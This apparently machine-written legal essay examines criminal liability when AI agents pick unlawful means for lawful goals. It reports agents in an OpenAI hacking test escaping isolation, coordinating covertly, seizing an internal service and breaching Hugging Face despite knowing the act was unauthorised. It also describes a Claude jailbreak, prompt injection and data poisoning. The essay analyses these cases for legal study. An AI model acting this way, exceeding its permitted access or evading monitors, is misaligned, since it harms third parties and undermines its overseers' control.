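# Criminal liability of users and developers when AI agents choose harmful means

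## When an AI agent breaks the law to finish a lawful task

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out many steps towards it. Sometimes the goal is lawful and the steps are not. Courts cannot at present convict an AI agent, so any criminal liability must fall on people or companies. The two main candidates are the user, the person or firm that gives the agent its task, and the developer, the company that trains the underlying model or builds the agent. In the difficult cases, neither chose the unlawful step. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they chose to do or for risks they chose to run, and it has no settled answer when a machine chose how to reach the goal.

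### Delegating a goal

A person who breaks a window with a hammer chooses both the window and the blow, whereas the user of an AI agent describes an outcome and leaves the agent to choose how to reach it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that a chatbot can list the best trains from Paris to London, while an agent can also buy the ticket. Krook compares the user to a landlord who hires an estate agent to let a flat. The comparison fits the delegation but not the liability. A court can punish an estate agent, and a landlord does not become a criminal merely because the estate agent commits a crime on the landlord's behalf. The developer also shapes what the AI agent does, through training and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to every request. The AI agent therefore works under instructions from both the user and the developer.

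Financial trading shows the difference between a tool and a delegate. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) contrasts two generations of trading software. The older programs executed rules that a trader had written. After US share prices collapsed for some twenty minutes in 2010, investigators followed a digital trail to Navinder Sarao in Britain, who had used a fast program to carry out his own plan for "spoofing" the market (placing orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders). Newer systems receive a goal such as maximum profit and work out a strategy from market data and the results of their earlier trades. Nerantzi and Sartor call them "closer to agents than to simple tools". Such a system could arrive at spoofing because it is profitable, even if no person had thought of it. The system would need only the ability to select actions towards a goal that it cannot itself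 revise, not free will or malice.

An agent can break the law in pursuit of a lawful goal because people leave so much out of the goals they state. A human assistant told to "get me more followers" supplies the unspoken limits. An agent may lack them, or may give them too little weight against the goal. Krook cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Krook's examples include an agent that posts disinformation to promote a social media account and a trading agent that turns to insider dealing. In a real incident, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during its training without any prompt to do so.

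### The elements of a crime

Most serious crimes consist of an act (*actus reus*) and a state of mind (*mens rea*, or fault element). A user's act is often only typing a prompt and giving the agent access to accounts or money. Failing to act rarely counts. Under section 2.01(3) of the Model Penal Code, a 1962 American Law Institute model statute that many US states have drawn on, an omission can lead to liability only if the definition of the offence covers omissions or the law imposes a duty to act. This matters to developers because the complaint against them is often that they left out a safeguard.

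Some offences also require a result, such as a death or a loss, and then the prosecution must prove causation. It must show that the result would not have happened without the defendant's act, which is true of almost any prompt to an agent that then causes harm. It must also show that the link between the act and the result is close enough for the law to attribute the result to the defendant. Another person's free choice between the act and the result usually breaks that link, but lawyers disagree about whether a machine's choice does too.

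The perpetrator is the person whom the law treats as committing the offence. An accessory is guilty because they helped or encouraged someone else's offence, and in England they can be tried and punished as a perpetrator. An AI agent can be neither, because it is not a person. When it does the forbidden act alone, there may be no perpetrator, and so no offence for anyone to have assisted. The fault element can also be separated from the act, because a human may have the intention while the machine carries out the act. The 2019 review *Artificial Intelligence Crime* quotes McAllister's remark that robots can "splinter a criminal act" in this way.

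Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code sets out the clearest scheme for the fault element. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* extracts give the general rule that a person is guilty only if he or she acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the offence requires, with respect to each material element. These four levels run from most to least blameworthy. The drafters wanted legislatures to use them in place of older terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains had no fixed meaning.

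| Level | State of mind | Example: a person burns down a shed and someone asleep inside dies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to do the act or bring about the result | The person lit the fire in order to kill the sleeper |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the nature of the act, or practically certain of the result | The person only wanted the shed gone, but had seen the sleeper and was practically certain that the fire would kill |
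| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | The person knew that people often slept there and did not look |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not, in gross deviation from a reasonable person's care | The person never thought of anyone being inside, although there was bedding at the door |

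The prosecution must prove fault for "each material element" of an offence. Selling stolen goods involves an act (selling) and a circumstance (that the goods are stolen), and a seller who has no idea where the goods came from lacks fault as to the circumstance. Similarly, a user may know that an agent is sending emails but not that the emails contain lies. Where an offence names no level of fault, section 2.02(3) requires at least recklessness. The main exceptions are strict liability offences, which need no proof of fault for at least one element.

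The Code is not law anywhere, but legislatures have copied it. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the same four levels for murder, felonies and misdemeanors, but not for minor "violations". England has no such code, and its courts and statutes use intention, knowledge, recklessness and, for a small number of offences, negligence. In both countries, awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence. This distinction matters a great deal here because users and developers of AI agents will generally say they had no idea the agent would act as it did.

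### The ordered crime

Three cases differ in how closely a person's state of mind is connected to the agent's conduct. In the simplest, a user orders a crime. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to organise a bank robbery. The agent draws up a plan and hires people through online labour platforms, one to rent a van, another to drive it, and others to teach the user to shoot and pick locks. Some or all of these people, whom Krook calls taskers, may not know what the work is for.

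If the crime takes place online, the agent may do nearly all of it. Krook describes a case that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified in November 2025. Chinese hackers bypassed Claude's safety restrictions ("jailbreaking") and directed it against thirty targets around the world. Claude did most of the work by itself, and a few of the attacks succeeded. In such a case, the user wants the offence and leaves only the details to the agent.

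### The pyramid scheme

In Krook's other main example, a user tells an agent, "make me lots of money." The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays earlier members from the fees of later ones. It writes a planning document, designs the accounts and hires people on the platform Fiverr to found a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, with weekly gatherings and a small invented religion to inspire the followers. The user is shocked to discover this on returning.

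The goal was lawful, if vague, and the user never had a pyramid scheme in mind. Krook does not say whether the user had seen this agent break rules before, how much money and access the agent had, or whether information came back during those weeks that the user chose not to read. A jury would want to know these facts, and small changes in them could raise or lower the user's level of fault.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

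The remaining case is real. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness in each task and warned that any other approach would fail, which matters for any argument about intention. The three investigators,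 two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

OpenAI switched off much of its usual protection for the test because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had left out the classifiers that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The test also lacked the system prompts of its commercial products and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The agents were still isolated, with no direct internet access and a connection only to an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI did not run its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day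 before the breach of Hugging Face. In another later check, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of up to a hundred or more.

Ordinary security monitoring was running, and it gave some warning. The technical report that OpenAI published in August sets out the sequence:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the package service, and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
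- On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and closed the routes it knew of.
- On 7 July the cyber tests resumed. By the next day agents were on the public internet again.
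- Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started a new investigation, and on 20 July staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The leaders who handled the July response did not, by OpenAI's account, see at the time what the messages between agents meant.

By then, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, had reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in the public models and datasets. The company had also informed law enforcement, although it did not yet know whose agents had gained access. OpenAI's report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A later Hugging Face timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI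 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, reconstructs about 17,600 separate actions. The only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed to relate to this benchmark and a similar one.

Both companies first said the agents' motive was to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues partly correct this. Many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would reject flags obtained by the wrong method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in could not have improved any result. The investigators, who relied heavily on an AI model to read the transcripts, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

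Many of the agents noted the limits of the task in their written reasoning. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and continued in order to reach the goal. A few refused to take part. If a human employee had written those words, a prosecutor would treat them as evidence of knowledge, but a court cannot try an AI agent. OpenAI was both user and developer, it had forbidden the method, and as far as its published account shows, no employee wanted the intrusion. London solicitors Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) questioned within days whether a hacking offence that requires intent would cover such conduct.

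Similar disclosures followed elsewhere. Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that models of theirs had entered other organisations' systems during testing.

### The responsibility gap and hard AI crime

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the underlying problem the "responsibility gap". A manufacturer traditionally answers for defects in its product because it controls how the product behaves. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, and Matthias argued that it is hard to justify holding the manufacturer responsible without that control. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody answers for what it does. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies the idea to current AI agents under the name "liability gap".

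Nerantzi and Sartor define an "AI crime" as an AI agent intentionally doing something that would be a crime if a human did it with the appropriate fault. They call it a "hard AI crime" when no human is criminally responsible for it under existing rules. In such a case, the agent selects its own actions towards a goal that somebody else has set, and humans take no part in its decisions along the way. The people who made, sold or used the agent did not intend the crime and could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the offence requires an ulterior purpose, as market manipulation does, the agent must also have acted for that purpose. Nerantzi and Sartor's model case is a trading agent that discovers spoofing for itself.

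A hard AI crime can therefore be identified only at the end of a legal inquiry, because the definition requires the absence of human fault, and fault includes recklessness and criminal negligence as well as intention. The ordered crime is plainly outside the category. Putting the pyramid scheme inside it from the start would assume that the user ran no unjustified risk, which is the point in dispute. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves treat the category as narrow. Their later chapter, *Crimes without criminals* (2025), sorts the harms that AI systems cause into easy, medium and hard cases and finds a culpability gap only in the hard ones.

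How narrow the category is depends on what a person has to foresee. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that nobody can rule out in the abstract that an autonomous agent will do something harmful, but they think that convicting people on that ground alone would amount to liability without fault. They propose deterring the agents directly by building sanctions into how the agents weigh their options. Their argument is persuasive for a user who has never seen an agent misbehave, but less so for a company whose staff have already found its agents in control of a system they were not supposed to control, as OpenAI's had on 5 July. OpenAI could still argue that an attack on another company is a different event, since its staff had seen damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure and had closed the routes they knew about. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, which places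 AI agents in a category between "persons" and "things", would still allow punishment of people who delegate to an agent carelessly or fail to build a mechanism for legal compliance into it.

Even when there is a gap in doctrine, prosecutors may charge whichever human was nearest to the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 accident involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Prosecutors saw no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver behind the wheel.

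### Krook's count

Krook has tried to measure the gap by examining four actors (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the human tasker) in each of five scenarios. For each of the twenty pairs of actor and scenario, Krook asks whether the actor did a relevant act, had the fault element and would therefore be liable. The scenarios are a misaligned agent (the pyramid scheme), a criminal user who orders the crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users acting together, and a network of agents that pass work to one another.

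| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, through criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Network of agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

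Krook counts one pair with clear liability, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability, and concludes that the law needs reform. These totals add up only if the ten include the two developers whose liability is "unlikely" and the nine include the one whose liability is "very unlikely".

The nine cases without liability look less alarming on inspection. Five concern the AI agent itself, which no present rule could make liable in any scenario. The unknown user is a familiar problem of detection, since an unidentified burglar also escapes conviction. The other three are the user and the developer of the misaligned agent, and the developer in the network of agents. For the user who asked for lots of money, Krook enters "None" under fault on the ground that the user did not intend the crime. But intention is only the highest level of fault, and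 Krook does not consider whether that user was reckless.

In another respect, the count may be too hopeful. Every row includes a tasker who might be guilty, because Krook's agents hire people for physical work. The agents that entered Hugging Face hired nobody. When an agent works entirely online, there is no tasker to hold liable, and if Krook is right about the misaligned agent, its row then contains no liable person. The claim of a gap therefore rests mainly on the user and the developer of an agent that went wrong by itself, and it holds only if no existing doctrine makes either of them liable.

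## Innocent agency, and whether the AI's own choice breaks the chain of causation

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person commits an offence by using someone else who performs the act without guilt. If a man persuades someone who is insane to kill his enemy, the killer has a defence, and the man never touched the victim. The common law avoids acquitting both by treating the killing as the man's own act. An AI agent also acts without guilt in the legal sense, so the doctrine is an obvious candidate for holding its user or developer liable. But it also raises a question about causation, because an agent that chooses its own means might seem to be the real cause of the harm.

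### The doctrine and its cases

The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a chapter in a guide to Australia's federal Criminal Code, begins with the English case of *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to administer it. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother had never asked the boy to do anything, but the law treated his act as hers, and because she intended the death, she was guilty of murder. Someone who orders a crime from an AI agent will usually also get the result they wanted by a route they had not planned.

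The High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004) traces the history of innocent agency. An accessory's guilt ordinarily depends on a perpetrator's guilt, so without a special rule, a person who used a blameless intermediary would escape liability. Two of the judges used a definition that the English Law Commission published in 1972. Under it, the guilty person "intentionally causes" the physical elements of the crime, wholly or partly through the acts of someone who lacks the required fault or the capacity to commit a crime. The guilty person must also have the fault element of the offence, and section 11.3 of the Australian Code expressly requires fault for each physical element.

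"Causes" has a narrow meaning here. The Attorney-General's Department compares two passengers in a car. One openly plies the driver with alcohol, helping the driver commit a drink-driving offence, while the other gives the driver alcohol secretly. Only the second procures the offence, because that passenger brings it about without the driver deciding to drink.

*Cogan and Leak* (1975) applied similar thinking to rape. Leak persuaded a friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent, though Cogan believed that she did. A summary of *Regina v Cogan and Another* records that both men appealed against their convictions. The Court of Appeal accepted that Cogan's belief, although unreasonable, was an answer to the charge under the law of the time. It upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting, because Leak "was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". Krook wrongly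 writes that Cogan was never charged and that Leak was guilty as the principal. The court described Cogan as an instrument but convicted Leak as an accessory, so the case does not fit neatly under either innocent agency or accessory liability.

*Cogan and Leak* also illustrates an old objection to innocent agency. Peter Alldridge argued in "The Doctrine of Innocent Agency" (*Criminal Law Forum*, 1990) that the doctrine strains the principle of legality, under which the state may punish only what the law has already defined as a crime. Many offences describe something a person does with his or her own body, and convicting someone who did no such thing stretches the words. Leak also could not have committed the offence himself, because in 1975 a husband could not in law rape his wife. The Australian Code avoids that result by attributing the intermediary's conduct to the defendant only if it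 would have been an offence had the defendant done it.

In *White v Ridley* (1978), a man sent drugs to Australia by air, then tried and failed to stop the airline from carrying them in. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction. The airline knew nothing of the drugs and served as his innocent agent. Similarly, someone who orders an AI agent to commit a crime and then tries to call it off may still be liable unless the attempt succeeds.

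### Software as an agent or an instrument

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed applying the doctrine directly to software. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, summarises this model, "perpetrator-via-another". If a child, a person with a severe mental impairment or an animal does the forbidden act on someone's instructions, the law treats the instructor as the perpetrator. An owner who orders a dog to attack is an example. Hallevy puts the AI program in the dog's place and either the programmer or the user in the owner's. (Hallevy's other models concern the natural and probable consequences of a program and the direct guilt of the AI itself.)

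Whether the existing rules allow this depends partly on their wording.

| Rule | Whose conduct it covers | Fault required of the person behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | That of an "innocent or irresponsible person" whom the defendant causes to act | The kind of fault that is sufficient for the offence |
| US federal law, 18 USC 2(b) | Any act that the defendant "willfully causes", if it would be an offence when done directly | Wilfulness, and any further fault in the offence |
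| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | That of "another person" whom the defendant procures | The fault element for each physical element |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | That of another through whom the defendant commits the offence | Intention |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, article 25(3)(a) | That of "another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible | Intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise |

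Four of these rules are about using another person, but the US federal provision refers only to an act, which makes it the easiest to apply to software. The German rule expresses the idea of a *Hintermann* (man in the background) who controls what another person does. The International Criminal Court has drawn on that idea.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, argues that someone who uses an AI system to commit a war crime is a direct perpetrator under the Rome Statute, just as if they had pulled a trigger. The Statute also covers committing a crime through another person, who need not be criminally responsible, but Coco says an AI system is not yet a person in law: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." Coco adds that the distinction matters little in practice, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

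Even when the human wants the crime, calling the AI an innocent agent rather than an instrument can affect the argument in court. In *Pinkstone*, the judges explained that an intermediary who is conscious of guilt may become the perpetrator, leaving the person behind as an accessory. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that their actions were arguably unauthorised. If a court treated such an agent like a person, the defence could argue that it was not innocent. The user would then be an accessory to a perpetrator whom the law does not recognise. This difficulty does not arise if the agent is an instrument, because the prosecution does not have to prove that an instrument was innocent.

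*Pinkstone* also concerned intermediaries with purposes of their own. Pinkstone sent methylamphetamine from Sydney to Perth as air cargo. The airline carried it unwittingly, and its acts counted as his. At Perth airport, police officers in airline uniforms handed the box to the man who came to collect it. Two of the judges held that this last act could not count as Pinkstone's, although it was exactly what he wanted, because an intermediary who acts in order to incriminate the sender is not the sender's instrument. (The conviction stood because sending the drugs was enough for the offence.) This reasoning probably does not help a user whose AI agent pursued some aim of its own, such as the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, because the police officers were responsible adults who had decided to frustrate a crime. An AI agent is more like Hallevy's dog, which has inclinations of its own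 and is still never a perpetrator.

Both judges who discussed the doctrine at length in *Pinkstone* preferred "instrument" to "agent" even for human intermediaries. They thought "agent" wrongly suggested a relationship like that between a client and a representative. The instrument view is also better for software, as long as nobody infers from the word that the user controlled every step.

### Where the doctrine stops

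The ordered crime meets each requirement. Krook's bank robber asks for a robbery, and so intentionally brings about the conduct that follows and has the intention that robbery requires. It does not matter that the AI agent worked out the details, just as it did not matter in *Michael* that a child delivered the poison. The hackers who directed Claude at thirty targets are in the same position. Only conduct within the user's intention is attributed to the user in this way. If the agent committed a quite different offence along the way, the prosecution would need another basis for holding the user liable for it.

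Innocent agency does not make the user who asked for "lots of money" liable for the pyramid scheme, for two reasons. First, the user set the agent going but did not intentionally bring about a pyramid scheme. Second, the doctrine can attribute an act to another party but cannot supply a state of mind, so even if a court attributed every one of the agent's acts to the user, it would still need to find the fault element of the offence in the user's own mind. If the mother in *Michael* had honestly believed that the vial contained medicine, she would not have been guilty of murder, even if the court had treated the boy's act as hers.

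The innocent agency argument is weaker still for the Hugging Face intrusion, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intentionally caused conduct that the company's own instructions had prohibited.

The Model Penal Code allows liability through innocent agency in more cases than the Law Commission's definition does, because it requires only the kind of fault that is sufficient for the offence. A person who recklessly causes an irresponsible person to do harm can therefore be guilty of an offence of recklessness. If a court extended "irresponsible person" to software, or treated the AI agent as an instrument, the user in the pyramid case could not rely on a lack of intention alone. The prosecution would still have to prove that the user was reckless, and the doctrine of innocent agency does not help to prove it.

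### An AI agent that hires unknowing people

The roles can also be reversed, with an AI agent using people as innocent instruments. Krook imagines a user who jailbreaks an agent and orders a terrorist attack. The agent hires people online for separate errands: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding out where a major sporting event will take place and buying tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and nobody who does only one can see the plan.

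AI agents can already advertise jobs for people on a website called RentAHuman. In February 2026, it carried a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook notes that some users call the site a scam. The advertisement still shows how little a hired person needs to know, since the same wording would work for a package with drugs inside.

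Innocent agency applies readily to this arrangement if a human ordered the crime. The hired people lack fault and the AI agent is an instrument, so their acts count as the user's, even though each person did only a fragment of the crime. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a fraudster sends a false order to a supplier and has an unwitting helper collect the goods. The law combines the fraudster's deception and the helper's collection into one offence. The user need not know the names of the people involved, since the mother in *Michael* did not know that the boy would act at all.

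A hired person who understands the plan loses this protection. In Krook's example, the agent tells a firearms instructor that "their human" wants to rob a bank. Such a person may be guilty as a perpetrator or an accessory, depending on what they do. Someone who suspects the truth and chooses not to ask is harder to classify, and may be liable through wilful blindness.

Krook concludes that responsibility moves upwards from the innocent worker to whoever coordinates the crime. This works only if there is a guilty human further up. In the pyramid scheme, the people whom the agent hires to found the company and run the meetings may all be innocent. Above them is the AI agent, which the law cannot convict, and above the agent is a user who did not want the scheme. There is then nobody with the necessary fault to whom innocent agency can attribute the workers' acts, so a prosecutor would have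 to use a doctrine that does not depend on intention.

Krook's other illustration, *Saunders and Archer* (1573), also differs from the pyramid case, which involved no intention to kill. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her, but she gave it to their daughter, who died. The mother was an innocent intermediary, and Saunders was guilty because the law transferred his intention from his wife to his daughter.

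### Whether an AI agent can make a free, deliberate and informed choice

Where an offence requires a result, another person's later act can break the chain of causation. *Causation in the Law*, by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, states the usual rule that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility if the second means to exploit the situation and is not working with the first.

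The House of Lords applied this idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies from it. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams had explained the reasoning by comparing a person to a kettle. Putting a kettle on a stove causes the water to boil. Urging a person to act may make the act much more likely, but does not cause it in the same sense, because the person still decides.

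The user of an AI agent gives it reasons and instructions, as one would to a person, but a machine carries them out. Some of the agents at Hugging Face considered the rules before going on, which looks deliberate and, up to a point, informed. It is much less clear that they were free, since they were choosing steps towards a goal that someone else had set. They are also not persons, and Hart and Honoré's rule is about persons.

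The law lets a second person's choice break the chain of causation because it regards that person as responsible for the choice. A five-year-old can also choose, in the everyday sense, but the boy's choice in *Michael* did not break the chain. As long as an AI agent is incapable of guilt, its choices should have no greater effect than the boy's. A user who argues that no one committed a crime because the agent is not a responsible being can hardly also argue that the agent's independence means the user did not cause the harm.

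One argument for treating the AI's choice as breaking the chain is that the users of a learning system may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to call them the cause. Coco cites the opposing view of the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, that a machine's autonomy need not break the chain because humans ultimately define how it functions. The unfairness is real, but for most serious offences the fault element already deals with it, because a user who could not have predicted the harm will also lack intention and recklessness. Causation matters more in offences that require little or no fault, where disputing it may be the defendant's only way to avoid liability.

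Even if courts accepted that an AI agent's choice could break the chain of causation, the choice would still have to be informed, and how much a person must know is disputed. In the Court of Appeal case *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), Peter Farquhar had knowingly drunk whisky that Field made available to him. The trial judge told the jury that giving him the whisky could still be a cause of his death, unless Farquhar knew that Field intended it to kill him. In 2025 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred the conviction to the Court of Appeal on the ground that the jury had been misdirected about causation. People who jailbreak an agent often give it a false story about the purpose of the work. If the agent believed the story, courts would face the same question of how much it had to know for its choice to be informed.

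### Ordinary and extraordinary events

An AI agent's conduct might break the chain of causation even if it doesn't count as a choice. A sufficiently freakish storm or equipment failure can relieve a defendant of responsibility for the result, though neither involves a decision. The leading English discussion is the House of Lords' decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept a tank of diesel in its yard and had connected the outlet to a drum outside the protective wall. The tap had no lock. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, an unknown person opened the tap on 20 March 1995. All the diesel ran into the drum, over the yard and down a drain into the river.

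The company was guilty of causing the pollution, although a stranger had opened the tap. According to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), such cases depend on whether the third party's act, or the natural event, was ordinary or extraordinary. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, regarded vandalism as an ordinary fact of life and a terrorist attack as extraordinary. The company did not need to have foreseen this particular vandal to be guilty.

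If courts applied the same distinction to AI agents, the answer would change with experience. Before any agent had broken out of a test environment, an escape might have seemed extraordinary. By 7 July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, its staff had found agents using forbidden internet access and in control of an internal service. Another escape onto the internet the next day would be hard to call extraordinary. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face was extraordinary is more arguable, because attacking an outside company goes further than escaping onto the internet. For the pyramid scheme, the answer would depend on how often agents with similar goals and access had turned to fraud.

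*Empress Car* does not, however, apply to every offence. Lord Hoffmann stressed there that the answer to a causation question "will depend upon the rule by which the responsibility is being attributed". The pollution statute imposed strict liability on businesses that keep dangerous substances, in order to make them guard against interference. Courts might well apply the same reasoning to a statute that required users to keep their agents out of other people's computers. But in *Kennedy* the House of Lords declined to extend it to drug deaths, and it would not apply to homicide, at least where a responsible human made the later choice.

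### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

When a person jailbreaks an AI agent, a responsible human stands between the developer and the harm. The hackers who misused Claude knew what they were doing and worked to get around its restrictions. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, their choice would normally stop a court from treating the developer as the cause of the harm. *Kennedy* makes this a strong argument even for a developer who expected misuse, since the drug supplier also knew exactly what his customer was about to do. Krook compares this with American product liability, where a claimant must show that nobody substantially altered the product after it entered the market. The developer could still be guilty of helping or encouraging the user's offence, which does not require proof that the developer caused it.

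Planted instructions put the user in the same position as the developer. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and the AI agent reads and follows it while doing a legitimate task. The attacker has the intention and uses the agent as an instrument. Coco opens with a military version, in which a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets. Unaware of this, the enemy's forces deploy the system and strike civilians. Coco regards the specialist as a direct perpetrator, while Sassòli treats such a case as perpetration through another. On either view, the specialist is responsible for the crime despite the machine's processing and the soldiers' unwitting involvement.

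An honest user whose agent follows a command planted by someone else can argue that the user was not at fault and that the other person's free act broke the chain of causation. The second argument would be less secure under a statute like the one in *Empress Car*. Hidden commands are a familiar form of attack, so a court might treat them like the vandalism of an unlocked tap in that case, as an ordinary event that does not break the chain.

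A dishonest user could also blame an invented attacker. Kingston describes earlier cases in which defendants blamed a Trojan, a malicious program that hides on a computer. In one British case, a computer that held indecent images of children also held eleven Trojans. In another, a teenager accused of disabling a website by flooding it with traffic argued that a Trojan had carried out the attack and then erased itself. The jury could not rule this out, and the defence succeeded. If nobody kept a record of the text an AI agent read before it acted, a prosecutor may struggle to disprove a claim that an attacker planted a command in it.

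### Whom people see as the cause

Jurors bring everyday ideas about causes to these questions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied those ideas in five online experiments with nearly 700 people from Britain and the United States. Participants read about a user, Henry Brown, whose AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it deserved blame. They also rated how far each party could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without that party's contribution.

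In the first experiment, Brown asked the system only to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank. This is close to the pyramid case. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and Brown's at 42. They rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second experiment varied who had chosen what, with 52 to 56 people in each group.

| Who chose the goal and the means | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
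|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first row fits the law of innocent agency. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants saw him as the main cause, although the AI carried it out. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment in which both parties were human and people generally picked the one who carried out the act. They suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

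The other two rows are harder to interpret. Brown's rating as a cause fell by about thirty points once the AI chose the means, so participants gave its choice some weight. But he received almost the same rating when he had asked for nothing and only told the system he wanted money for a political campaign. A score of around 50 therefore cannot show that people hold a user responsible for setting a goal, because participants may have given any human in the story a middling score.

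In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack the bank, the human scored above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. An AI's choice thus seems to leave more causal responsibility with the instructor than a human's choice does. But the instructor also changed from a human to an AI, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would keep the instructor human and change only whether an AI or a human chooses to hack.

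The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests and the user left the agent unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the user when the user had ordered the crime, and about as highly as the AI when the AI had chosen it. Adding the developer also lowered the user's ratings, and the drop was significant when the AI had chosen the means. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against a responsibility gap, since people continued to see humans as causes, but it is evidence only about public attitudes. Participants were told that the developer had done something wrong, and a causation rating does not establish the fault element of any crime.

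The last experiment described the same AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, this description lowered the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had acted the same way. A defence lawyer could exploit this by describing the software to a jury one component at a time.

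## Intention: whether setting a goal means intending the means

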